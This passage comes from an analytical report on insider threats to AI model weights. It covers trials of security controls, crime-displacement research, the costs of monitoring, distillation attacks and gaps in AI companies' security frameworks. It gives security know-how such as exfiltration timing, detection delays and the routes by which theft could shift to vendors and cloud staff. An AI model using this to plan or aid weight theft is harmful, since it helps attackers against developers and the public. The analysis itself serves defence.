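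| A server is flagged for theft in a given week | 13% | 315 weeks of work |
| An employee tries to steal weights in a given year | 0.1% | 47,000 years of work |

A company with 5,000 staff, half of them under the new control, would need almost 19 years to complete the last trial. The true numbers would be larger in every row where the same person appears more than once, because one person's actions tend to be similar.

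The company would also have to know about every attempt. Suppose ten employees a year steal something and the company notices half of the thefts. It then introduces monitoring that cuts thefts to six and detects 90% of them. Recorded thefts rise from 5 to 5.4, so the monitoring seems to have failed even though it prevented 40% of thefts. Olken avoided this problem by measuring the roads himself, and the restaurant researchers did so by running the software on old records. An AI company can't detect theft through a physical inspection like Olken's, because copying something leaves the original unchanged.

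Even a reliable result might not reassure an AI company. Cutting theft by 22% would be valuable to a restaurant, but if an AI company had a 10% chance of losing its weights over some period, the same reduction would still leave a 7.8% chance of a loss it can't reverse. Someone stealing weights may also be much harder to discourage than a restaurant server or a village official, especially if a state is behind the theft, and none of the experiments included anyone in that position.

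How well this evidence applies to spies depends on how a control works. Monitoring and audits work largely by changing what people decide to do, so evidence about restaurant servers is a poor guide to spies. A limit on outbound data, if it holds, slows a spy as much as a careless intern because it doesn't depend on what either decides. The experiments are therefore most useful to an AI company for ordinary misconduct, such as reading another team's restricted files or keeping old notes. For the theft of model weights, the company needs to test directly whether its barriers hold and how quickly anyone notices an attempt.

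### Tests that an AI company could run

No AI company appears to have published a trial of whether any control reduces employee misconduct. The closest is probably Anthropic's test of its monitor, but that concerned AI agents rather than employees. Several more useful tests look feasible, and none requires waiting for an employee to steal something.

A company could test a control by hiring a red team, meaning people with permission to attack its systems, and giving them the same access as an ordinary engineer. The team would try to steal a worthless file as large as a real model, with and without the control in place. The company would record how often they got it out, how long this took and how much they had moved before someone intervened. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about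 300 failures in a row. Because red teams have nothing to fear from getting caught, these tests measure how well controls block and detect a theft but not how well they deter one.

A company that tests its two-party approval by sending approvers improper requests could easily turn the tests into an experiment. It could send about 400 requests over a year, half in the current format and half in a format that requires specific details, and compare how many of each are approved. It should tell staff in general terms that such tests happen. This will probably make approvers more careful, so they will approve a smaller share of improper requests than they did before testing began. That complicates the research but improves security as long as the tests continue.

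Security staff could measure time to detection by planting harmless but suspicious events in the logs and timing how long their colleagues take to open a case. The slowest responses matter more than the average. Copying a 2-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. If one in ten planted events takes longer than that to detect, a thief would finish unnoticed about one time in ten, even if the typical event is detected in six hours.

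For common minor breaches, a company could adapt the hospital trial. The hospital left half of its offenders without a warning for up to seven months, and then disciplined everyone. An AI company could instead introduce a warning system to its teams in random order over several months, until every team has it, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. The company could also measure how much research time the system takes up, which managers will want to know before they make it permanent.

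Companies have a reason to keep their test results private, since a published failure rate may tempt a thief. They could still give the figures to an outside body that publishes only the combined totals. If several companies took part, each would also need to run fewer tests.

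## Does blocked wrongdoing move elsewhere?

A red team can show whether an egress limit stops people copying model weights, but not what a real thief would do next. Critics of opportunity reduction think each new control only changes how the thief steals from the company, and sometimes makes the theft worse. The limit doesn't remove his motive, which might be a debt, a grievance or a foreign intelligence service threatening his parents. If he can't copy the weights, he may be able to write down how the company trained the model. An intelligence service with orders to obtain a model is even harder to deter, because it can try one route after another for years.

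Someone who wishes the company well has no reason to look for another way to harm it, so if the critics are right that blocked wrongdoing moves elsewhere, relying on loyalty looks better than reducing opportunity. But vetting can also move wrongdoing elsewhere, because a state whose recruit fails a frontier company's checks can try a vendor with weaker ones.

It is hard to believe that all blocked wrongdoing reappears somewhere else. The criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if everybody removed the security they already have. Most people would say yes. If they are right, existing security must prevent some crime rather than only moving it. Further security measures may prevent less crime than the first ones did, but it would be odd if they prevented none.

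### Six kinds of displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five things an offender can change when a measure gets in the way: the time, place, target, method and offence. Other criminologists add a sixth kind of displacement, in which a new offender takes over from one who has stopped. Guerette prefers to call this replacement because no individual has changed how they offend, though the victim's loss is just as great.

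| Kind | Example from ordinary crime | Possible form at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A burglar waits until a patrol has gone | An employee waits for a repair job that gives him access to the weights |
| Place | A drug dealer moves to the next street | A thief tries a less protected data centre, or another developer |
| Target | A thief picks an older car without the new lock | An employee takes research secrets instead of weights |
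| Method | A burglar comes in at the front because the back is blocked | A rival copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers |
| Offence | A robber takes up shoplifting | An employee who can't steal a model sells access to it |
| Offender | A new dealer replaces one in prison | A foreign state recruits a contractor instead of an employee |

Guerette says that diffusion of benefits, the opposite effect, happens in two ways. Offenders may overestimate how far a measure extends, or they may decide that offending now takes too much effort for the reward. An employee who hears that security staff question people about access to weights may assume that they also question people about access to code, which would make the code safer even if he is wrong.

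### How often researchers find displacement

Guerette and Kate Bowers searched more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 that examined displacement or diffusion, or allowed others to do so. These contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Guerette's breakdown by kind covers 572 of them.

| Kind | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
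|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These are percentages of observations, so they don't mean 26% of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise in burglary on the next street would count as displacement, even if it had some other cause.

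The even balance between the two effects also depends heavily on the observations about place. Without them, 300 observations remain, of which 28% show displacement and only 17% show diffusion. An AI company has most reason to fear changes of target, method and offence, so the headline figures are probably a little too optimistic for it.

A measure can displace some crime and still reduce crime overall. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts displaced and prevented in 13 of the studies, and on average less crime moved to nearby places than was prevented. Bowers and other colleagues saw the same pattern in a 2004 study of locked gates across the alleys behind English houses. Burglars gradually began to enter through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

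Older reviews broadly agree. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. René Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies is more mixed than its supporters sometimes suggest. It found no displacement in 22 studies and at least some in the other 33.

Later reviews concentrated on policing. One from 2011 found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to surrounding streets as crime was to move there, and one from 2012 found a small but statistically significant spread of benefits. Both looked mainly at small areas, so crime could have moved beyond the places they checked. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) therefore reviewed 43 studies of larger areas. A meta-analysis of 20 of them found no significant displacement or spread of benefits overall. These reviews are not fully independent, because they share some studies and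 several researchers.

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues designed an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, to look for displacement, whereas most evaluations set out to measure something else and checked for it afterwards. They studied one area known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution, using interviews, fieldwork and more than 6,000 street observations. Guerette reports that conditions improved in the surrounding areas too. Some offenders told interviewers they had stayed put because other offenders controlled the places they might have moved to.

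Burglars' own accounts also suggest that many give up easily. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the early 1980s what they did after something stopped them, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and went home.

### German helmets and motorcycle theft

*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989), one of the best-known studies of displacement, examines how a West German helmet law affected motorcycle theft. West Germany began requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1976 but introduced on-the-spot fines only in August 1980. The study found that the requirement had no effect on theft until the fines began. By 1986, the rate of theft had fallen to less than 40% of its 1980 level. Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse is unlikely to have a helmet, and once the police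 enforced the law, a rider without one stood out.

Mayhew and colleagues then considered what the thieves might have done instead. They listed four reasons for stealing a motorcycle: to sell it, to keep it, to ride it for fun or to get home late at night. They expected the helmet law to have little effect on people who steal to sell or keep, because those thieves plan ahead and would bring a helmet. A joyrider might take a car instead, and someone stranded late at night might take a car or a bicycle.

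Neither car thefts nor bicycle thefts rose enough to make up for the fall in motorcycle thefts. Thieves took about 100,000 fewer motorcycles in 1986 than in 1980. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, much as they had in the years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose at first but ended more than 50,000 below where they started. The bicycle figures are hard to interpret because stronger locks had arrived and household insurance had stopped covering bicycles, which may have made owners less likely to report a theft.

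All other kinds of theft together rose by about 400,000 over the same years. Mayhew and colleagues mention this to show that a shrinking teenage population does not explain the fall in motorcycle theft, but it also means the figures can't rule out some displacement into other crimes. They thought displacement unlikely because most of the alternatives were so different from stealing a motorcycle. Robbing a pedestrian for the taxi fare, for example, requires a willingness to use violence and carries a heavier sentence.

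Offenders who are blocked from one crime are most likely to switch to another with similar "choice structuring properties", Cornish and Clarke's term for the features that make an offence possible and attractive to a particular person, such as the skill, time and risk involved. Mayhew and colleagues give the example of a broker who can no longer profit from insider trading. He might try another fraud, but he is unlikely to start mugging people.

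They also cite two cases where crime did move. After British manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars in 1971, thefts of older cars without them rose. Street robberies in New York increased after a successful campaign against muggings on the subway. Theft could likewise shift to an AI company's older models if the company protected its newest model but left last year's on servers with older security.

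The helmet study is encouraging about insiders who act on impulse, but it provides little evidence about those who plan ahead. Granting only temporary access to model weights has the same limit, because a spy will have prepared a good reason for requesting it, just as a professional motorcycle thief brings a helmet.

### Measuring how much has moved

The standard measure of displacement compares what happened near a project with what happened inside it. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets out this measure, the weighted displacement quotient. Let *A* be the number of crimes in the treated area, *B* the number in a nearby area and *C* the number in a control area that the project could not have affected. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the quotient is

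(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rise from 50 to 60 nearby, while the control area stays at 200. The numerator is 60/200 − 50/200, or 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.20. The quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the gain was displaced. The project prevented 40 crimes in the treated area, and 10 more occurred nearby.

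If crime fell in the treated area relative to the control area, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates diffusion. At −1, displacement cancels the whole reduction, and below −1, the project has increased the total number of crimes.

The control area can change the answer. Suppose the other numbers stay the same but crime in the control area falls from 200 to 160, a drop of a fifth. Without the project, crime would probably have fallen to 80 in the treated area and 40 in the nearby area. The project therefore prevented only 20 crimes in the treated area, while the nearby area had 20 more than expected, which makes the quotient −1.

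Because the counts are small, the rise from 50 to 60 could also be a coincidence. If crimes happen independently, chance alone will often change the difference between two counts of this size by about 10 (the square root of 50 + 60), and the quotient doesn't account for this. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) explains that nobody can calculate a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) for the quotient, and introduces a different statistic that has one. Neither statistic would help much at an AI company that knows of two or three serious incidents a year.

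#### Counting harm as well as offences

The quotient treats every offence as equal, which is reasonable when burglary moves to the next street but not when one kind of offence replaces another. In the first example, the project prevented 40 crimes and displaced 10. If each replacement does *h* times as much harm as one of the original crimes, the net benefit is

40 − 10*h*

At *h* = 0.1 the project keeps nearly all of its benefit. At *h* = 4 the benefit falls to zero, and above that the project does more harm than good. Criminologists call a shift to less harmful crime "benign" displacement and a shift to more harmful crime "malign" displacement.

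The harms at an AI company differ by much more than this. Suppose new rules prevent 40 cases a year of staff using an internal model for private projects, but one of the people blocked steals the weights instead. Only 2.5% of the prevented cases are displaced, but if the theft does more than 40 times the harm of one private project, the company would have been better off without the new rules. Conversely, if a thief who can't reach the weights takes a research secret worth a tenth as much, the harm falls by 90% even though all of the offending has moved.

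It also matters whose harm is counted. Guerette notes that police officers may worry less about crime that has moved outside their jurisdiction. An AI company could likewise be pleased that a foreign state has given up on its systems and turned to a competitor's, but the public is hardly any safer if the competitor's model is about as capable.

### Why displacement can go unseen

Researchers must decide where to look for displaced crime before they can calculate the quotient. For burglary, the surrounding streets make sense because burglars prefer places they know. Guerette warns that offenders may instead move somewhere that supplies no data, or switch to a crime that victims rarely notice or report. He therefore accepts that the published figures may understate displacement. Evaluations also tend to have short follow-up periods, and researchers have seldom asked the offenders themselves.

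Much of this research concerns street and property crime, partly because police records already show what happened, where and roughly when, so a researcher can compare two neighbourhoods with little effort. Companies have less reason to publish their incidents, and an offence like describing a training method to a friend may leave no record.

The workplace evidence is mixed. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and Guerette reports no sign that offenders moved to the other crimes researchers thought plausible. In Indonesia, however, more relatives of officials got paid work on village roads when audits made it harder to steal the road money. Olken found this only because he asked who was working on the roads.

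The same difficulty would be worse at an AI company, because its own logs cover only some of the places where displaced wrongdoing could appear. If theft moves from employees to a vendor, the evidence will be in the vendor's records. A competitor might also stop trying to steal documents and hire the people who wrote them, in which case there may be no offence to record. A company that sees fewer alerts after adding a control should therefore check with its vendors and cloud providers before concluding that wrongdoing has fallen.

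### Where a blocked thief might go

Mayhew and colleagues' method, which starts with why someone wants an item, works fairly well for model weights. Someone who wants to run a model without its safeguards needs a working copy or access to one. A written training method is a poor substitute unless they have the computers and staff to use it. A rival developer has both, and might prefer the method because it can use it for its next model too. An employee who only wants money will take whatever they can sell. Someone who wants to hurt the company can damage its work without taking anything.

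If a company locks up its weights, it should expect the would-be buyers who turn to research secrets instead to be mostly those who can train models themselves. This shift still benefits the company somewhat, because stolen weights are ready to use, while a buyer with a stolen training method must complete a long and expensive training run to produce a model.

#### From employees to vendors and cloud staff

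Controls on employees also make it more attractive to go through other people with access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's contractors used a stray credential to reach models outside their assigned work, so a vendor's staff can sometimes reach a powerful model from outside the company's offices.

Cloud providers are a more serious concern because they run the machines that hold the weights. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that a 14 May 2025 update to the company's policy dealt with the post's concerns. The update excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that Anthropic commits to resisting. The post's author inferred that Anthropic counts a provider's employees as insiders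 and its executives as sophisticated insiders.

That is the author's interpretation of a short reply and may be wrong. The "at most as secure" rule is also slightly too strong, since confidential computing could in principle protect weights from the people who run the machines. Until that hardware is ready, the provider's staff are an obvious alternative for an intelligence service that finds a developer's engineers too closely watched to recruit. The developer can reduce this risk by contractually requiring providers to adopt its own controls, such as two-party approval and prompt reporting of incidents.

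#### From theft to recruitment

A competitor that can't get an employee to copy files can offer her a job. She brings her skill and memory, and if she respects her confidentiality agreement, the competitor has broken no law. Guerette points out that people who lose a criminal opportunity may meet the same need legitimately, and lawful hiring is a fair example. Her former employer still loses something, but less than if she had also taken the documents, and she can get what she wants without committing a crime.

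Recruitment by a hostile state is different, because the state may want the insider to stay at the company. Blocking remote theft by hackers could increase this kind of recruitment. A company that greatly improves its defences against outsiders should therefore expect more attempts to recruit its staff, and should tell them so.

#### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a great many questions, without an insider or a stolen file. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. It reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a better target, not a blocked one, so this isn't evidence of displacement. But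 it does suggest that an organised copier can change its plans much faster than a burglar who has to learn a new neighbourhood.

*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that Anthropic's new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. In the quotient's terms, this is a large improvement in the treated area. The evidence doesn't show whether the distillers gave up, moved to another company's models or began looking for someone who could get them the weights.

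#### When closing other routes makes theft more attractive

Anthropic appears to expect some wrongdoing to shift towards theft. According to the blogger's summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company argues that closing the other routes to a capable model that lacks safeguards makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

The table gives a simple version of this argument, with invented numbers. An attacker values stolen weights at 10 and a less capable distilled copy at 6. He chooses the route with the higher value after subtracting its cost, and gives up if both would leave him worse off.

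| Situation | Gain from distilling | Gain from stealing weights | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling costs 2, stealing costs 7 | 4 | 3 | Distils |
| Distilling now costs 5 | 1 | 3 | Steals |
| Stealing now costs 12 as well | 1 | −2 | Distils |
| Distilling now costs 7 as well | −1 | −2 | Gives up |

In the second row, he turns to theft even though stealing the weights is no easier or more rewarding than before. Displacement is not inevitable, because he stops when both routes take enough effort, as in the last row. But a very rich state might value the model at 100, and then none of these levels of effort would deter it.

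This prediction is based on incentives, and attackers may not weigh their options so carefully. Someone who is good at collecting a model's answers through thousands of fake accounts may not know how to recruit an engineer, just as the broker in Mayhew and colleagues' example does not know how to mug people. A large intelligence service is the most likely exception because it can employ both kinds of specialist.

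The prediction still affects which protection a company should put in place first. If it blocks distillation before it protects the weights, it may temporarily be in the situation described in the second row, where stealing the weights is the attacker's best option. Protecting the weights first avoids this, and the company loses little because it will need that protection anyway.

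## What does reducing opportunity cost in trust and research speed?

Even a control that stops a theft without moving it elsewhere has drawbacks, and they fall mostly on honest staff, who wait for approvals, put up with clumsier tools and know that somebody reads their logs. More seriously, critics object that control may turn some of these people into the disloyal employees it was meant to guard against.

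### Does control breed disloyalty?

Many people do more than their contract requires because their employer trusts them to. If the employer then restricts them, they may take it as an insult and do less. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) describes another possible mechanism. Employees are unsure how selfish their colleagues are, and a new restriction suggests that management has seen bad behaviour, so they conclude that such behaviour is more normal than they had thought. An insulted researcher might only stop working late, but she might also stop reporting things that worry her.

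In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published the best-known test of this argument, a laboratory game for pairs of strangers. The "agent" starts with 120 units of money and can give some to the "principal", who receives twice the amount given. The principal first chooses whether to require a minimum gift. When the minimum was 10 units, agents gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it. The rule forced the least generous agents to give something, but the more generous ones cut their gifts by enough to leave the principal worse off on average.

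Later experimenters have often failed to find this average loss. Hagemann (2007) found a gap of almost the same size, 5.3 units, but it could have been chance. That study had only 30 agents in each version of the game, compared with Falk and Kosfeld's 72. Ploner and colleagues (2012) found losses in one group of participants and gains in another. But Kessler and Leider note that in most of these replications some people did give less when controlled. The resentment therefore looks real, and the net effect of control depends on how many selfish people it also restrains.

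Kessler and Leider ran their own version with 464 students and a minimum of only 4 units. Pairs could first make a non-binding promise to give 40, which raised gifts, so they had further to fall. The table shows average gifts among pairs that made the promise.

| How the minimum came about | Partner did not want it | Partner wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| One player imposed it on the other | 29.3 | 23.6 |
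| One player chose it before either knew who would be giving | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Both players had to agree to it | 19.8 | 22.2 |

Control clearly backfired only in the first row, where one player restricted the other but not themselves. Requiring agreement stopped the minimum from backfiring, but it didn't make people more generous overall, since the third row has the lowest gifts in the table. Among pairs who had made no promise, average gifts were higher in all three versions when the partner wanted the minimum.

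Kessler and Leider conclude that control leaves the principal worse off only if it is one-sided, if people would have been generous without it, and if it is too weak to get much out of the selfish. The last condition is especially useful for security. Let *r* be the share of thefts that a control blocks, and *d* the proportional rise in attempts that resentment causes. Successful thefts then change by a factor of (1 + *d*)(1 − *r*), so the control makes things worse only if

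*d* > *r* / (1 − *r*)

If a control blocks 10% of attempts, an 11% rise in attempts cancels its benefit. If it blocks half, attempts would have to double, and if it blocks 90%, they would have to increase tenfold. An effective egress limit can therefore still reduce risk even if resentment of it leads to many more attempts. Cameras over every desk may catch so little that the extra attempts from resentment would probably cancel their benefit.

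### Monitoring and rule-breaking

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) studied monitoring at work rather than in games. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This doesn't show that monitoring caused the misconduct, because a company whose staff steal has more reason to monitor them.

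The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks, told half that they would be working under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. In Sykes and Matza's terms, this is a denial of responsibility, one of the excuses that clear rules are supposed to remove. The same effect could occur at an AI company without any ill will, if a researcher assumes the software blocks everything forbidden and stops asking herself whether she should send a file.

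These results seem to conflict with the restaurant study, in which theft fell and revenue rose after monitoring began. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offence when detection brings an immediate response, as when a shop worker knows he could be fired for what a camera records. But a field experiment by Belot and Schröder (2016), *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, found that monitoring had no effect on theft, with 10% of participants stealing overall. Monitoring also made people considerably less punctual, and it improved the quality of their work only when combined with harsh incentives. These results fit the idea that workers retaliate when an employer distrusts them.

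Across many studies, the average effects of electronic monitoring are small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with misconduct. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. The misconduct figure comes from only 11 samples, nearly all from field studies, where cause and effect are hard to separate. The offences included personal use of the internet at work, which is very different from stealing a model.

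The evidence doesn't support the claim that monitoring generally ruins a workforce, but it also gives managers no reason to expect better work. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) suggests the average effects may be small because opposing effects cancel out. If so, the details of a monitoring system matter more than whether a company has one.

### What makes controls acceptable

Defenders of opportunity reduction reply that staff mainly resent controls that nobody explains, that single people out or that serve only the employer. Some of the evidence supports this. In Thiel and colleagues' experiment, monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the reward they had been promised. Ravid, White and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance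 of Workers*. Kessler and Leider also cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Cohen-Charash and Spector that linked fairer procedures to better work and less theft and damage.

Employees' reactions to monitoring also depend on who sees the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study that gave 886 people workplace scenarios. They felt more anxious about being judged, and accepted monitoring less, when managers had access to the results. In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction when the system gave feedback on people's work, but −0.10 when it didn't. These comparisons rest on few studies, but they suggest that being graded bothers people more than being recorded. An AI company should therefore let only its security staff see security logs, and forbid managers to use them in appraisals,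 which managers will be tempted to do because the logs also show who starts late.

The evidence that explaining monitoring helps is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Thiel and colleagues mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations and found that more monitoring went with more stress, whatever purpose the workers thought it had. Neither team leaders who consulted their staff nor influential works councils, the elected bodies that represent German employees, made a clear difference. Both findings could hold, since people may accept a control and still find it stressful.

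Kessler and Leider's game provides better experimental support for applying a control to everyone. If executives can skip two-party approval, it becomes the one-sided kind of control that backfired, and screening by nationality is inherently one-sided.

Controls can protect staff from coercion as well as from wrongful blame. An employee who can't copy the weights on his own is less useful to a foreign service that threatens his parents. This protection works only if those making the threats know about the rule, so a company should say publicly that no employee can move the weights alone. The argument is sensible, but none of these studies tested whether it makes staff more willing to accept controls.

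### How controls slow research

The staff time a control takes depends mostly on how often it interrupts people. Suppose 50 engineers each request access to the weights once a month, and each request takes ten minutes of an approver's time and makes the engineer wait half an hour. The total is 400 hours a year, less than a quarter of one person's working time. If 1,000 researchers needed the same approval five times a week, the total would be more than 150,000 hours a year, or the working time of about 85 people.

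These hours can understate the harm of waiting, because the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be. If each experiment takes two days, a team can run 100 in 200 working days. With a half-day wait before each one, it can run only 80. Researchers can do other work while they wait, but that line of research still moves a fifth more slowly.

Barriers between teams prevent some conversations. If ten teams can all talk to one another, there are 45 possible pairs, but dividing them into two closed groups of five leaves only 20. Managers will tend to underestimate this loss, and any warnings the barriers suppress, because nobody records a conversation that didn't happen.

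Poor tools also weaken security. Suppose a strict research tool stops 95% of improper copying within it, but is so slow that staff do 30% of their work elsewhere, where nothing stops copying. Overall, it stops about 67%. A looser tool that stops only 80%, but that staff use for 98% of their work, stops about 78%. The company should therefore measure how much work takes place outside its approved tools. It should first treat frequent workarounds as a sign of a problem with the tool, because punishing them straight away teaches people to hide them.

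#### Anthropic's isolated environments

Anthropic built its prototype isolated environments mostly to learn the drawbacks of such strict control. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company decided in May 2026 to postpone the first phase of this work from 15 May to 30 September so that the staff working on it could speed up a long list of ordinary security improvements. It expected those improvements to do more for safety over the next few months. At the time, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible soon.

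By 19 October Anthropic had also looked into which systems would take longest to change for isolated work. It published no figures from its productivity tests and did not say whether it had become more confident that its researchers could work in isolation.

Such a test can measure how much longer a job takes, but not the value of ideas that teams never exchange. An early trial may also overstate the lasting slowdown, because people get faster as they learn a new system. But Anthropic's prototype did not focus on matching physical security, so the test may miss the time that staff would lose to guarded rooms and searches.

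### Comparing the measures

Anthropic's decision in May was a comparison between two ways of spending the same people's time. A company can make such comparisons explicit by estimating each measure's net benefit over a year:

*prH* − (*S* + *D* + *T*)

Here *p* is the chance of a harm, or the expected number of cases if the harm is common. *H* is the cost of the harm, and *r* is the share of the harm that the measure prevents. *S*, *D* and *T* are the costs of staff time, delay and lost trust. Lost trust is the hardest to price, but a company can start with resignations. If a measure drives away five researchers a year and replacing each one costs $2 million, *T* is at least $10 million a year.

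All the figures in the next two tables are invented. Costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Measure | Staff time | Delay | Lost trust | Small leaks prevented | Weight theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log review with quick warnings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 50% | 5% |
| Two-party approval for weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| Isolated research network | 50 | 140 | 10 | 10% | 80% |

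Suppose small leaks cost $10 million a year in total. The second table shows each measure's net benefit, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions about the theft of model weights.

| Measure | 1% chance of losing $1 billion | 1% chance of losing $100 billion | 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review with quick warnings | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Two-party approval for weights | 4 | 499 | 49 |
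| Isolated research network | −191 | 601 | −119 |

If a theft would cost $1 billion, log review ranks first and isolation costs far more than it saves. If a theft would cost $100 billion but is no more likely, isolation ranks first and log review last. Even at $100 billion, though, isolation costs more than it saves if the chance of theft is 0.1% instead of 1%, and nobody can currently tell these two chances apart. The two cheap measures are worth having in every column, so a company can adopt them without first agreeing on how costly or likely a theft is.

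The measures also overlap. Once two-party approval has halved the risk, isolation can prevent only 80% of the remaining half, so its net benefit in the middle column falls from $601 million to $201 million.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $99 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses will use the left-hand column and reject isolation, although the middle column, which includes the public's losses, favours it.

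## What do company policies and laws require, and which insiders do they leave out?

Published promises and laws can push a developer to consider losses that would fall on the public, if they cover the people best placed to cause harm and somebody can check compliance. The main AI companies have all made promises about insiders, but these set no standard that a company could fail to meet. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were among 16 companies that agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. All five except xAI had gone further in 2023, when they told the White House that they would limit access to people whose jobs require it and run programmes to detect insider threats.

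### Five company frameworks

Each of the five has also published a framework for managing severe risks from its models. The table lists Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and four frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may no longer be the latest.

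| Company and version | Promise that bears on insiders | Main method | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain protections that cover insiders without access to systems that process weights | Limits on access, monitoring | Firm for existing protections; stronger ones are goals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Apply strict security controls to models it rates as highly capable | Least privilege, monitoring, outside audits | OpenAI may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
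| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Match security to RAND's levels, which cover insiders from SL3 upwards | Depends on the level | Recommended levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Let only a small group reach the riskiest models | Limits on access | For the most dangerous models, as far as "commercially practicable" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | Mostly unspecified | A general standard with no stated test |

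These promises rely much more on limiting access than on vetting. That is sensible, given how poorly vetting predicts theft, but the promises leave significant gaps. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and reserves SL4 for those that could automate AI research. So a model could help someone make such weapons without the framework calling for protection against the company's own staff. xAI's reference to motivated non-state actors is ambiguous, because it could include employees who steal for money or mean only outside criminal hackers.

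These companies can change their own frameworks, so the frameworks don't bind them the way a contract would. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, although readers easily got the impression that it couldn't. GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's latest rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

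### Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it does not promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, in effect from 14 May 2025, includes stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass harm. The policy lists the attackers that ASL-3 security must resist, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees".

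A footnote to "internal employees" then excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which the footnote defines as risk from someone who has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill and falls outside the standard.

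The footnote also excludes state-compromised insiders, whatever their access. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". Eight days after the change took effect, the company activated ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave three reasons in the policy's changelog:

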